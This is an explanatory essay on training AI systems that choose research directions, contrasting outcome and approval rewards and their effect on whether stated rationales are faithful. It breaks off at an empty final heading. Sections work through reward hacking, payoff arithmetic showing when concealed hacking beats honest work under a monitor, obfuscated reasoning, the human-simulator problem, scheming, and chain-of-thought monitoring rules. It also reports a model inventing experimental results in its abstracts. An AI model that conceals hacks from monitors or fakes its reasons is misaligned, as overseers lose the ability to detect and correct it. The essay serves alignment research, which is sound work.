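# When AI Systems Are Rewarded for Their Reasons: Optimization Pressure on Stated Rationales

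## How an AI system can be trained to choose research and to explain its choice

Some AI systems now propose research topics as well as helping to carry out the research. Most are large language models, and developers shape their behavior largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer who wants good research proposals can reward the system for how its choices turn out. A developer who also wants to know why the system made those choices can reward explanations that please a reader, or penalize ones that look suspicious. The two rewards can favor different answers, and researchers disagree about whether to reward explanations at all.

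*Research taste* is the ability to judge and propose research directions that turn out to matter, and AI systems are so far worse at this than at carrying out research. OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), yet the company's researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to its September model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen, and the best attempt reached 15% of that technique's gains. Zhong, Xu and colleagues found in *IdeaTaste* (2026) that language models writing proposals from the literature up to 2025 reached about 18% of the human level at matching the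 ideas researchers published in 2026.

A research direction can take years to prove itself, but funders have to choose before then. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations in every year after publication, with no end date. A laboratory that must decide this month which project gets its computers cannot wait for that total, but it can ask the system to explain its choice now. If the explanation is sound and gives the system's actual reasons, it lets a human expert catch a mistaken assumption or a bad motive before the money is spent.

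### The choice, the trace and the rationale

Suppose a laboratory asks a language model whether to fund a cheaper way to train models or a new test for them. The *choice* is the model's recommendation, such as the cheaper training method. Choices vary in scope. The system described in *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) receives its starting problem from a human expert, then forms its own hypotheses and runs its own experiments. A more independent system would also choose the problem.

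Before it answers, the model may write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, for itself, in which it compares the projects, tries out arguments and drops some of them. The *rationale* is the justification it then presents to its overseers. The two can differ a good deal, even when the recommendation is the same. For example, the model might dwell in its trace on the committee's having always liked projects that save money, but mention only scientific merit in its rationale.

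A trace or rationale is *faithful* when it reports the considerations that produced the choice. It is merely plausible when a reader would accept it as an explanation, whatever produced the choice. Readers can judge whether a rationale is plausible by reading it, but testing whether it is faithful takes some kind of experiment. If a system says it chose a project for its low cost, for example, then raising the cost in the question should change the recommendation. If the recommendation does not change, cost was probably not what mattered. A faithful rationale also does not show that the choice was good. "The title resembled a famous paper" could be a faithful account of a poor choice, and a sound choice can come with an invented reason.

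A *monitor* is a person or model that reads traces or outputs and flags signs of misbehavior. Because a monitor has only the text, a plausible but unfaithful trace may give it nothing to flag.

Developers have two broad ways to score a model's output. An *outcome reward* depends only on how a choice turned out. An *approval reward* depends on how good a text looks to a human, or to a model standing in for one. Both are standard practice. Tong and colleagues recount that for mathematics and programming, developers score answers against known solutions, software tests or formal proof checkers. For looser qualities such as helpfulness, they collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model (a *reward model*) to predict those preferences, and use that model to score answers. Research proposals are hard to score against known answers, because no one yet knows how an untried idea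 will turn out.

*Optimization pressure* is the tendency of training to change a text in whatever way raises reward. It can affect a text even if no one grades that text. For example, when only the answer is scored, training will still strengthen a habit of writing in the trace if that habit leads to higher-scoring answers.

### Scientific Judge and its outcome reward

Tong and colleagues divide taste into judging ideas and proposing ideas. They trained a model for each, and together the two models use both kinds of reward. The first, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, A and B. It writes a reasoning trace and ends with a single letter, its prediction of which paper has more citations.

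The correct answers came from past citation counts. Starting from about 2.1 million preprints that appeared through 2024, the researchers paired papers from the same subfield and of similar date, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics. Without matching by subfield and date, a model could score well just by picking older papers and papers in crowded fields, which get more citations.

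The reward is 1 if the output's final letter matches the paper with more citations, and 0 otherwise.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer each question eight times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight answers name the right paper and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while another term in the formula limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

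That calculation does not depend on what the trace contains. A careful comparison of two methods and a page of rambling receive the same reward of 1 if both end on the right letter. But the update applies to the whole output, including the trace, so wording that tends to precede correct letters becomes more common, as does wording that merely happened to be there. The Judge's reasoning is therefore under optimization pressure although it is not graded. This pressure favors traces that help produce the right letter, with no separate reward for truthfully explaining the choice.

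This method works for teaching prediction. The table shows the larger of the two main models, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), before and after training.

| What the model had to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
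| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The scoring behind these figures was strict. Tong and colleagues showed the model every pair twice, with the papers in swapped order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "A" would score zero. But the contrasts in the main test were fairly clear, because the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the same test without special training.

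The published traces contain both foresight and memory. In one, the Judge compares two particle-physics papers from 2010 and prefers the one whose technique "has become a standard tool". This relies on knowledge of what happened later, which cannot help in judging a new idea. But memory cannot fully explain the Judge's accuracy. Training also raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, which came out after the underlying model was released.

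In another trace, the Judge had to choose between an academic framework for extracting information from documents and Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models. It correctly chose the Gemini report and gave "brand power" as one of its reasons. That reason is sensible for predicting citations but less sensible as scientific judgement, which illustrates a general limit of outcome rewards: they are only as good as the outcome that someone decided to measure. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that some important papers gather them slowly. They also found that the gains from training persisted on pairs of papers that shared an author and a subfield, so brand and reputation do not explain everything the Judge learned.

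The experiment measured whether the model chose the right letters, not whether its stated reasons led to those choices, so it cannot establish that the Gemini trace is faithful. The trace may well be faithful, and it looks candid because a model trying to impress a reader would be unlikely to cite brand power as a reason. One test would be to delete the Gemini name from the abstract and see whether the answer changes.

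### Scientific Thinker and its approval reward

The second model, Scientific Thinker, proposes research. It receives the title and abstract of a recent paper, writes a reasoning trace, and then writes the title and abstract of a follow-up idea. The new idea has no citation record to check against, so Tong and colleagues use the Judge instead.

For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025, the Thinker writes eight proposals. The Judge compares every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and the reward for a proposal is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

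$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j).$$

$G$ is the number of proposals, here eight, and $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if the Judge ranks proposal $i$ above proposal $j$ and 0 if it ranks it below. A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The rest of the training procedure is the same as the Judge's. For this work the researchers used the smaller Judge, which has 4 billion parameters and scores 77.3% on the main citation test.

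This is an approval reward, even though the Judge learned its preferences from outcomes. The Judge is still prompted to say which of the two papers has more citations, but neither paper exists, so no one can correct its mistakes by counting citations. The Thinker is rewarded for writing text that looks, to a model standing in for the scientific community, like something the community would cite.

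The Judge sees only the titles and abstracts of the two proposals it compares, not the Thinker's reasoning trace. As with the Judge, however, the training update applies to the trace as well as the proposal. If a certain way of reasoning produces winning abstracts, the Thinker will write that kind of reasoning more often, even though no reader has evaluated it.

The abstract contains both the proposed direction and the argument for it, so the choice and the rationale arrive together. In a published example, the trained Thinker proposes that a model should use its own uncertainty to guide its exploration during training. The abstract states that the method recovers more correct answers than its rivals and cites tests in mathematics, programming and science, but nobody had run those tests, and the Thinker had no way to run them. Training did not create this habit, since the untrained version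 invented results in the same way and the instructions had asked for an abstract like those in a typical academic paper. Still, the Judge compares proposals using texts like these, so the win rate does not distinguish a better direction from a better-sounding account of success.

The reward also can't be used to measure progress. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group of eight stays at one half throughout training. Finding out whether the ideas improved requires an outside test.

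Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained Thinker each propose an idea for the same 200 papers, and asked three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to decide by majority vote which idea had more potential. The trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% on 200 papers published after the training period. Its average win rate against the three other models themselves rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

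These effects are large, but the measure has much in common with the reward. The three voting models used the same prompt that the Judge had used in training. The paper reports no human raters, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not carry out any of the ideas. In defense of the method, they note that the same three-model vote picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. This offers some reassurance, but real abstracts report results that somebody obtained, and it is unclear how accurate the vote is when the results are fictional.

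The researchers also trained a second version of the Thinker, using as its reward model the plain 4-billion-parameter model from which they had made the Judge, before any training on citation data. This version won 73.0% of its contests on the first set of papers, against 81.5% for the version trained with the Judge. Learning from citations therefore added 8.5 points, but most of the improvement over an even split came without it. The plain model may already be fairly good at recognizing promising research, since it scores 58.1% on the citation test. Alternatively, language models may favor the same sort of abstract, so that a model trained to score well with one also scores well with others. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and the second is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a vote by language models.

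### Paying for the idea and paying for the reason

Other developers of approval-trained idea generators have tried to keep the pitch from earning reward. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained idea generators to suit the taste of individual researchers: two doctoral students and three language models, each of whom rated 2,000 ideas. For each of the five, a reward model learned to predict the ratings and then scored new ideas during training. Before the reward model reads an idea, though, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so that persuasive wording alone should earn nothing. The final reward is the predicted taste score minus a series of penalties, among them penalties for repackaging existing work and for stating expected outcomes as established results. (They call the second of these a faithfulness penalty. It concerns whether an idea's claims have support, which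 is a separate matter from whether a rationale reports what produced a choice.)

The precautions address the risk that an imperfect reward model can give ever higher scores to ideas that the actual researcher likes no better. Gu and colleagues list polished descriptions and claims of completed experiments among the features that might earn those scores. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they had people judge the results. The two students preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Both counts are above half, but small enough that chance could explain them.

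Neither team tried to train a model to explain its choices to an overseer. A laboratory that wanted such explanations would ask for a rationale with every recommendation and then need a way to improve the rationales. The easiest way is an approval reward, which is based on ratings from people or from a reward model that imitates them. The recommendations could be trained with an outcome reward like the one used for Scientific Judge. The system could then receive full reward for a good choice with a false reason, as long as the reason reads well.

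## Why two separate rewards can pull the reason away from the choice

Suppose a developer adds the two rewards together. For each recommendation, the system earns

$$R = O(\text{choice}) + w \cdot A(\text{rationale}).$$

$O$ is the outcome reward, $A$ is the approval reward, and $w$ is a positive weight on approval. The total reward depends on what the system chose and what it wrote, but not on whether the written reason influenced the choice. The two terms share no variables, so the system can maximize each one separately. The best *policy*, or rule for what to write, is to pick the choice with the highest outcome reward and then give the reason that readers like best.

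Take the laboratory that is deciding between a cheaper way to train models and a new test for them. Suppose the cheaper method would earn an outcome reward of 8 and the test 6. What actually leads the system to the cheaper method is that similar projects have done well before. It can admit this, which readers rate at 2, or it can write that the method removes a bottleneck for the whole field, which they rate at 5. With $w = 1$, the totals are:

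| | "Similar projects did well" (2) | "It removes a bottleneck" (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training method (8) | 10 | 13 |
| New test (6) | 8 | 11 |

The system earns the highest total by recommending the better project and giving a reason that did not produce the recommendation. The outcome reward is perfectly accurate in this example, but it doesn't correct the explanation, because the bottleneck reason adds 3 points in either row. Cutting $w$ to 0.1 shrinks that advantage to 0.3 but doesn't reverse it. The candid reason scores highest only if readers like it best.

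Most readers would judge the reason together with the choice, and would mark down an argument for the wrong project. But for any given choice, the reason they like best still earns the most. Judging the two together can also make the choice worse. If the best available argument for the cheaper method earns 3 and the best argument for the test earns 7, the totals are 11 and 13, and the system recommends the test, which is the worse project, because it is easier to defend.

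This result would change if the reward depended on the connection between the reasoning and the output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training objective with this kind of reward.

### Adding a penalty for flagged reasoning

Some developers care more about catching *reward hacking* than about getting pleasing explanations. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. A system that selects research projects might favor one with a flawed success test, because that project will pass whether or not the idea works. If the trace mentions the flaw, a monitor can flag it and the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward.

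Suppose the hack has a payoff of 10 and honest work has a payoff of 7. The penalty for a flag is $P$, and the monitor flags every hack that the trace discusses openly. The system can also produce *obfuscated reasoning*, a trace that looks harmless when the behavior is not. Concealing the hack lowers its payoff by $c$, perhaps because the model works less well when it cannot write out what it is doing, and the monitor still flags a concealed hack with probability $q$.

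| Behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | $7$ |
| Open hack | $10 - P$ |
| Concealed hack | $10 - c - qP$ |

Concealed hacking beats honest work when $10 - c - qP$ is more than 7, or in other words when

$$c + qP < 3.$$

The 3 is the extra reward the hack gets over honest work before any penalty. Hacking and concealing it yields more reward than honest work as long as the reward lost to concealment plus the expected penalty is less than 3.

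Suppose the penalty is 5 and concealing a hack lowers the reward by 1. An open hack then earns 5, which is less than the 7 for honest work. A concealed hack earns $9 - 5q$, where $q$ is the probability that the monitor catches it, so concealment beats honest work when $q$ is below 0.4. For example, a concealed hack earns 8 if the monitor catches one in five, but only 6 if it catches three in five.

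If the monitor never catches a concealed hack, the hack earns 9 whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000. When $q$ is above zero, a large enough penalty will make honest work the best policy, but it may have to be very large. With $c = 1$, the penalty has to exceed $2/q$, which is 10 if the monitor catches a fifth of concealed hacks and 200 if it catches a hundredth.

Large penalties also make false alarms more damaging. If the monitor wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$, honest work earns $7 - fP$, and concealment earns more than honest work when $c + (q - f)P < 3$. So if the monitor flags concealed hacks no more often than honest work, the developer gains nothing by raising the penalty.

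A small penalty has a different problem, which is that at a low $q$ it removes the evidence of hacking without stopping the hacking. With $P = 2$ and $c = 1$, an open hack earns 8, which is still more than honest work, so honest work is never the best policy. A concealed hack earns $9 - 2q$, so concealment is best when $q$ is below 0.5 and open hacking is best when $q$ is above it. With no penalty, an open hack would earn 10 and a concealed one 9, so the model would hack openly and the developer could at least read about the hacks.

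Penalties can still lead the model to do honest work. If honest work earned 9.5, the hack would gain only 0.5, less than the cost of hiding it. A penalty above 0.5 would then make honest work the best option, even if the monitor never caught a concealed hack. A concealment cost above 3 would have the same effect, given a penalty above 3. A cost that high is plausible for a hack that needs a long plan, if the model cannot carry out the plan without writing it down.

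Otherwise the developer has to rely on $q$, and $q$ may fall during training, since training strengthens whatever the monitor fails to flag. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several experiments in which training against a monitor lowered *monitorability*, how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing or will do.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

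Training can only strengthen answers that the model has written, so the model may not learn the highest-scoring strategy. If it writes a concealed hack once in 10,000 answers, then at eight answers per question, as in the training of Scientific Judge, it would write one for about every 1,250 questions. Meanwhile, the penalty might make all hacking so rare that the model learns to work honestly, even though concealed hacking would score higher. But concealment can also develop gradually, because a trace that is slightly vaguer than the others in its group and escapes a flag already scores higher.

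The formulas also treat the choice, the trace and the rationale as separately adjustable. But a language model uses the same parameters to produce all three, so a reward aimed at one can change the others. For example, penalizing talk of hacking might make a model less likely to hack, and rewarding attractive rationales might make its private reasoning read more like a sales pitch.

A model may also begin this training inclined to give its real reasons, because of the text it learned from or its earlier training. The term that limits the model's drift from its starting point would help preserve that inclination. Short training with a small $w$ might leave it intact, even though the highest-reward policy is unfaithful. The arithmetic therefore shows which way the rewards push the model, but how far it moves is an empirical question.

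These omissions mostly make the simple model too pessimistic, but in one respect it is too optimistic. It predicts that with no approval reward and no penalty, hacks will appear openly in the trace, because hiding one would bring no gain and a loss of $c$. Yan and Hewitt's results contradicted this prediction. They trained three language models on three tasks with rewards based only on the final output. For each task, they trained one copy of the model to follow the instructions and another to do something different. Depending on the task, the second copy was rewarded for exceeding the word limit in the instructions, for preferring answers from Google's Gemini over answers from Anthropic's Claude that people had liked equally, or for writing code that passed some tests and failed others.

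A separate monitor model then read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task. By the end of training, the models with the wrong reward hacked in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the control copies. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In many of the traces, the model still discussed the task as the instructions described it.

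Nobody had rewarded those traces for looking innocent. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reasoned mainly about their instructions but still learned to maximize the reward. In the payoffs above, $c$ was close to zero. These hacks need little planning, since a model can write too many words without first working out how. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about hacks that take many steps. The coding results also varied widely between training runs. Still, the experiment shows that a bad outcome reward alone can separate a model's reasoning from its behavior.

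### Informed oversight

Researchers described this problem before models wrote long reasoning traces. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it *informed oversight*. An overseer has to reward an agent's action, but the agent knows things about the action that the overseer does not. In one of his examples, a system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no one can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or reject every design they do not understand and lose any good ideas among them. A funder choosing between research directions faces the same dilemma.

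An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking. The LessWrong entry on *informed oversight* notes that the overseer could then score the action using all the information the agent had. But the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent's mind works. A reasoning trace in plain English seems to remove that difficulty, but only to the extent that the trace is faithful.

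Christiano also suggested rewarding explanations, as Saunders recounts in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The agent would choose an action and an explanation together, and its reward would be the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation was about the action. This resembles the formula at the start of this section, with informativeness in place of approval. The hope was that the agent would take good actions and disclose anything relevant to the evaluation. Saunders objects that the two parts of the reward can conflict, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation.

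Suppose an overseer would rate one project 9, but only 3 after learning of a hidden flaw. A second project has no flaw and would be rated 6. With a bonus of 2 for a full explanation, the system gets a reward of 9 for recommending the flawed project without explanation, 5 for recommending it and disclosing the flaw, or 8 for recommending the sound project with a full explanation. The reward is therefore highest when the system recommends the flawed project and explains nothing. If the bonus rises to 4, the three rewards become 9, 7 and 10, so recommending the sound project with a full explanation gets the highest reward.

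A bonus for informative explanations can work if leaving out the flaw lowers the score. But an overseer who doesn't know about the flaw may mistake an incomplete explanation for a full one and award all 4 points, so the flawed project earns 13. The bonus then rewards approval again, because the overseer can only penalize omissions they notice.

Christiano later proposed solving this by improving the overseer. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows and rewards whichever action it thinks best, the agent gains nothing by withholding information. He used the term *ascription universality* for a closely related property, in which a question-answering system is better informed than any simpler computation. It may be hard to make an overseer know as much as the agent. Very large teams of people working with AI systems might know that much, but there may also be effective kinds of reasoning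 that no team of humans can follow.

### The human simulator

Informed oversight concerns what a reward can encourage. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what a model might learn even when every reward it receives is correct. Their main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

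Some action sequences would produce good footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense also predict the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

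The natural way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people can be confident of the right answer. Two very different reporters would earn the same reward on these cases. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Both answer correctly in the simple cases because the person's belief is true. But when the system has undetectably tampered with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

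If the people who supply the training answers ever make mistakes, the human simulator actually scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes.

A model that writes rationales could similarly learn to work out what reason a reader would accept instead of reporting why it chose a project. In the two-reward formula, the problem came from a reward that did not depend on the link between reason and choice. The SmartVault example shows that accurate grading may not be enough either, if people can grade accurately only in easy cases. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to plain facts about the world, such as where the diamond is, and avoided questions about what an AI system is trying to do. Questions about a model's reasons are probably harder, since there is no physical object to check the answer against.

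"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several ways to favor the direct translator, a reporter that answers from what the system itself knows. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, and the operator's account is used as the correct answer. This would defeat a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful observer who checks every trick a human could think of. AI assistants might extend what people understand, but they could require far more computing than the original system, which might still know things the assisted humans did not.

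Other proposals penalize features of the reporter. A human simulator needs a model of how people see the world, so a penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, translating its concepts could be more complicated than simulating a person. A penalty on computing time fails in a similar way in some cases, though Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was more promising.

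Under their demanding standard, one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. A method that fails this standard has no guarantee of working, but it might still work on the systems people actually build. They did not regard the problem as hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those it judged to overcome all the counterexamples it had published by then. The center then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a human's guesses. But a reporter might earn that reward by using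 answers that people cannot check to send coded information to the second system, whether or not those answers were true. The center considered this ability a substantial extra assumption, so the idea did make it harder for a human simulator to earn the reward.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the argument into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and they replace the human simulator with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator, human or machine, would believe. In one example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the training does not determine whether the agent will predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults the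 engineer would miss.

One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the pattern of the mistakes is learnable, then every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one that earns the most reward possible however conditions change, is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. Evaluators of research proposals very likely make such mistakes. A consistent bias toward polished abstracts would be one example. But no real model earns the most reward possible in all conditions, so the theorem describes an ideal that training may only partly approach.

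Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator, though they do not prove that it will. The theorem covers training methods that do not favor one equally capable agent over another, and real methods may be biased toward honest agents or toward simulators. It also does not address methods that examine an agent's internal workings as well as its answers. The paper also has a more hopeful theorem, which shows that in suitable environments a capable enough agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones, so correct feedback rewards honesty in the cases it covers.

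*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design that partly addresses this problem. The system must state in ordinary language the unobserved facts that its prediction relies on, and assign them probabilities. Training rewards those statements for contributing to accurate predictions. A reason that sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. This supplies the link between reason and choice that the two-reward formula lacks, at least for knowledge the system can put into words.

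Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalizing inconsistent answers. They suspected that a reporter could learn to look consistent under any check people could apply, and that this might be easier than telling the truth. However, they called this argument "very far from watertight".

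## The case for leaving reasoning traces unoptimized

A developer who cannot write a reward for honest reasoning can leave the reasoning out of the reward. Graders then score only the model's final output. People and monitors may read the trace, but nothing they find in it goes back into training. The developer hopes that a model which gains nothing by making its trace look better will leave useful information in it.

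In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued for protecting reasoning traces. They wrote as individuals from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from government and independent research groups. They called the opportunity to monitor traces fragile and recommended doing so only in addition to other safety methods. They also allowed exceptions, so the strict rule against grading traces comes more from OpenAI's policy than from their paper.

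### A trace that no one grades

Before a language model produces a word, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Developers usually don't grade activations, so training changes them only because some lead to better answers than others. Korbak and colleagues observe that training can affect a reasoning trace in much the same way if the reward depends only on the final output.

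Write $z$ for a trace, $y$ for an output that might follow it, and $R(y)$ for the reward. What a trace is worth in training is the average reward of the outputs it leads to:

$$V(z) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid z)\, R(y),$$

where $\pi(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$ after trace $z$. How the trace looks to a reader doesn't enter into $V(z)$. If an incriminating trace and an innocent one lead to equally good outputs, training favors neither. If writing the plan down helps, as in the earlier payoffs, training favors the incriminating one.

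Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and harmless, so a model may learn never to announce in an answer that it intends to cheat. Korbak and colleagues think a reasoning trace may contain what the model has learned to keep out of its answers, because that lesson doesn't necessarily carry over to the trace. They don't make this claim about ordinary chat models that a user has asked to think step by step. In that case the reasoning is part of the answer, so training pushes it to look good like any other output.

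An ungraded trace is also useful as evidence of a model's goals. If developers penalize a model for cheating until they no longer see any, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to hide it better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes this ambiguity for *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The company's researchers looked for the model's goals in its trace, a method they say works only without optimization pressure on the trace.

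Such a trace is still under indirect optimization pressure, as Scientific Judge's was. "Unoptimized" here means only that no reward reads the trace.

### Necessity and propensity

Even without pressure to hide things, a trace can show a model's reasoning only if the model reasons in writing. Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for expecting that it will. Models need to reason in writing on hard tasks (*necessity*), and they tend to do so even on tasks where they don't need to (*propensity*).

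The argument from necessity rests on the design of the Transformer, which underlies nearly all leading language models. A Transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, information moves up from layer to layer and across to later tokens, but never back down. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most about 60 steps of computation in sequence before it has to write a token. That token then enters at the bottom of the stack, and the next pass can build on it. Writing a hundred tokens allows roughly 6,000 steps in sequence.

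So when a task is difficult enough to require a long chain of reasoning, a Transformer must use its written trace as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do. They call the combination the *externalized reasoning property*.

The architecture forces some information to pass through the tokens, but readers can understand it only because the model learned from its data to write readably. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, and Korbak and colleagues note that earlier models trained on outcome rewards sometimes drifted away from readable English. Even a readable trace may omit the part an overseer cares about. For example, a model could work out the engineering of a project over several pages while its reason for preferring that project stays in its activations.

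Necessity also helps only with harms that take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They leave open whether all of the most serious harms do. As people give AI systems more high-stakes work, a single bad action may be enough to cause serious harm.

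The evidence for propensity comes from models that wrote things like "Let's hack" in their traces when they exploited flaws in their rewards or obeyed instructions an attacker had planted. Korbak and colleagues also point to cases in which the trace revealed a model's aims before it had acted on them, and to others in which researchers learned from the trace that a test was broken.

However, this propensity is not a guarantee, because it might disappear if a model learns that someone is reading its traces, or if training penalizes long traces and the model starts skipping steps. Yan and Hewitt's monitor missed most hacks even though nobody had graded the traces. A clean trace on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem, though an openly incriminating trace is good evidence that there is one.

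Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity rather than propensity. Both now look less dependable than when they wrote. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a trace, which weakens necessity. It also found that reinforcement learning can raise *CoT controllability*, which is how often a model can alter its trace when instructed to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a large rise in controllability for GPT-6 Astra. A ban on grading traces can protect them from one source of damage, but these changes can have other causes.

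### What the rule forbids

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* uses *grader* to mean a language model that reads the record of a run and produces scores that inform the reward. The strict rule is that no grader may see the trace, even if its job is to score something else. A grader told to judge only the answer may still give a higher mark when the reasoning looks careful, which would make the reward depend on the trace.

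| Use of the trace | Under the strict rule |
|---|---|
| Score the final output without seeing the trace | Allowed |
| Score the final output with the trace in view | Forbidden |
| Reward or penalize the trace for its content, style or length | Forbidden |
| Read the trace and alert people to problems | Allowed |
| Stop an action because of what the trace contains | Allowed, if the stop does not affect the reward |
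| Repair a training task after a trace exposes a flaw in it | Allowed, at the price of some indirect pressure |

Korbak and colleagues want monitors in large part to stop actions. A monitor that flags a suspicious step could block it, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. This is simple once a model is in use and no longer learning, but during training a block can unintentionally become a grade. If a run that the monitor stops counts as a failure and earns 0, the open hack loses its 10 points because of its trace, which again penalizes flagged reasoning.

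Throwing away flagged answers doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers are honest and earn 7, two hack openly and earn 10, and two conceal the hack and earn 9. The average is 8.25, so training strengthens both kinds of hack, the open kind more. If a monitor flags the two open hacks and the developer discards them, the average of the remaining six answers is about 7.67, and only the concealed hacks score above it. No grader scored a trace, but training now strengthens only the concealed hacks. It would be safer to pause training and fix the task.

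Fixing the task removes the reward for a hack whether or not the trace reveals it, which is much better than a penalty. But Korbak and colleagues point out that even this could put a kind of evolutionary pressure on traces over many training runs. If traces expose seven of ten flaws in a set of tasks, developers fix those seven, and the next model can exploit only the three that no trace revealed. After enough rounds, the remaining hacks are the ones that models don't write about. This pressure should act more slowly than a penalty, since no model loses reward for revealing a hack during its own training. I don't expect many developers to leave known flaws in place to avoid it.

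Hiding the trace from graders also cannot prevent *feedback spillover*, in which rewards applied only to the output change the trace too. Korbak and colleagues list this spillover among the indirect pressures.

### Letting users read the trace

Publishing reasoning traces would let users notice and report problems, but it would also give a company reasons to clean up the traces. Korbak and colleagues therefore neither recommend publication nor advise against it. A model might consider an offensive reply before giving a polite one, or speculate about a user's health. If customers can see this, the company's lawyers and press office will want it removed, and the quickest way to do that is to train the model to produce traces that look safe.

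Readers can also influence a trace without anyone deciding to train it. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, and give better ratings when the reasoning is pleasant. A reward model trained on those ratings will pass on some of that preference, even if its input includes only final answers. The rule against optimizing traces therefore works best when the people who read traces do not influence the reward.

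### What the rule costs

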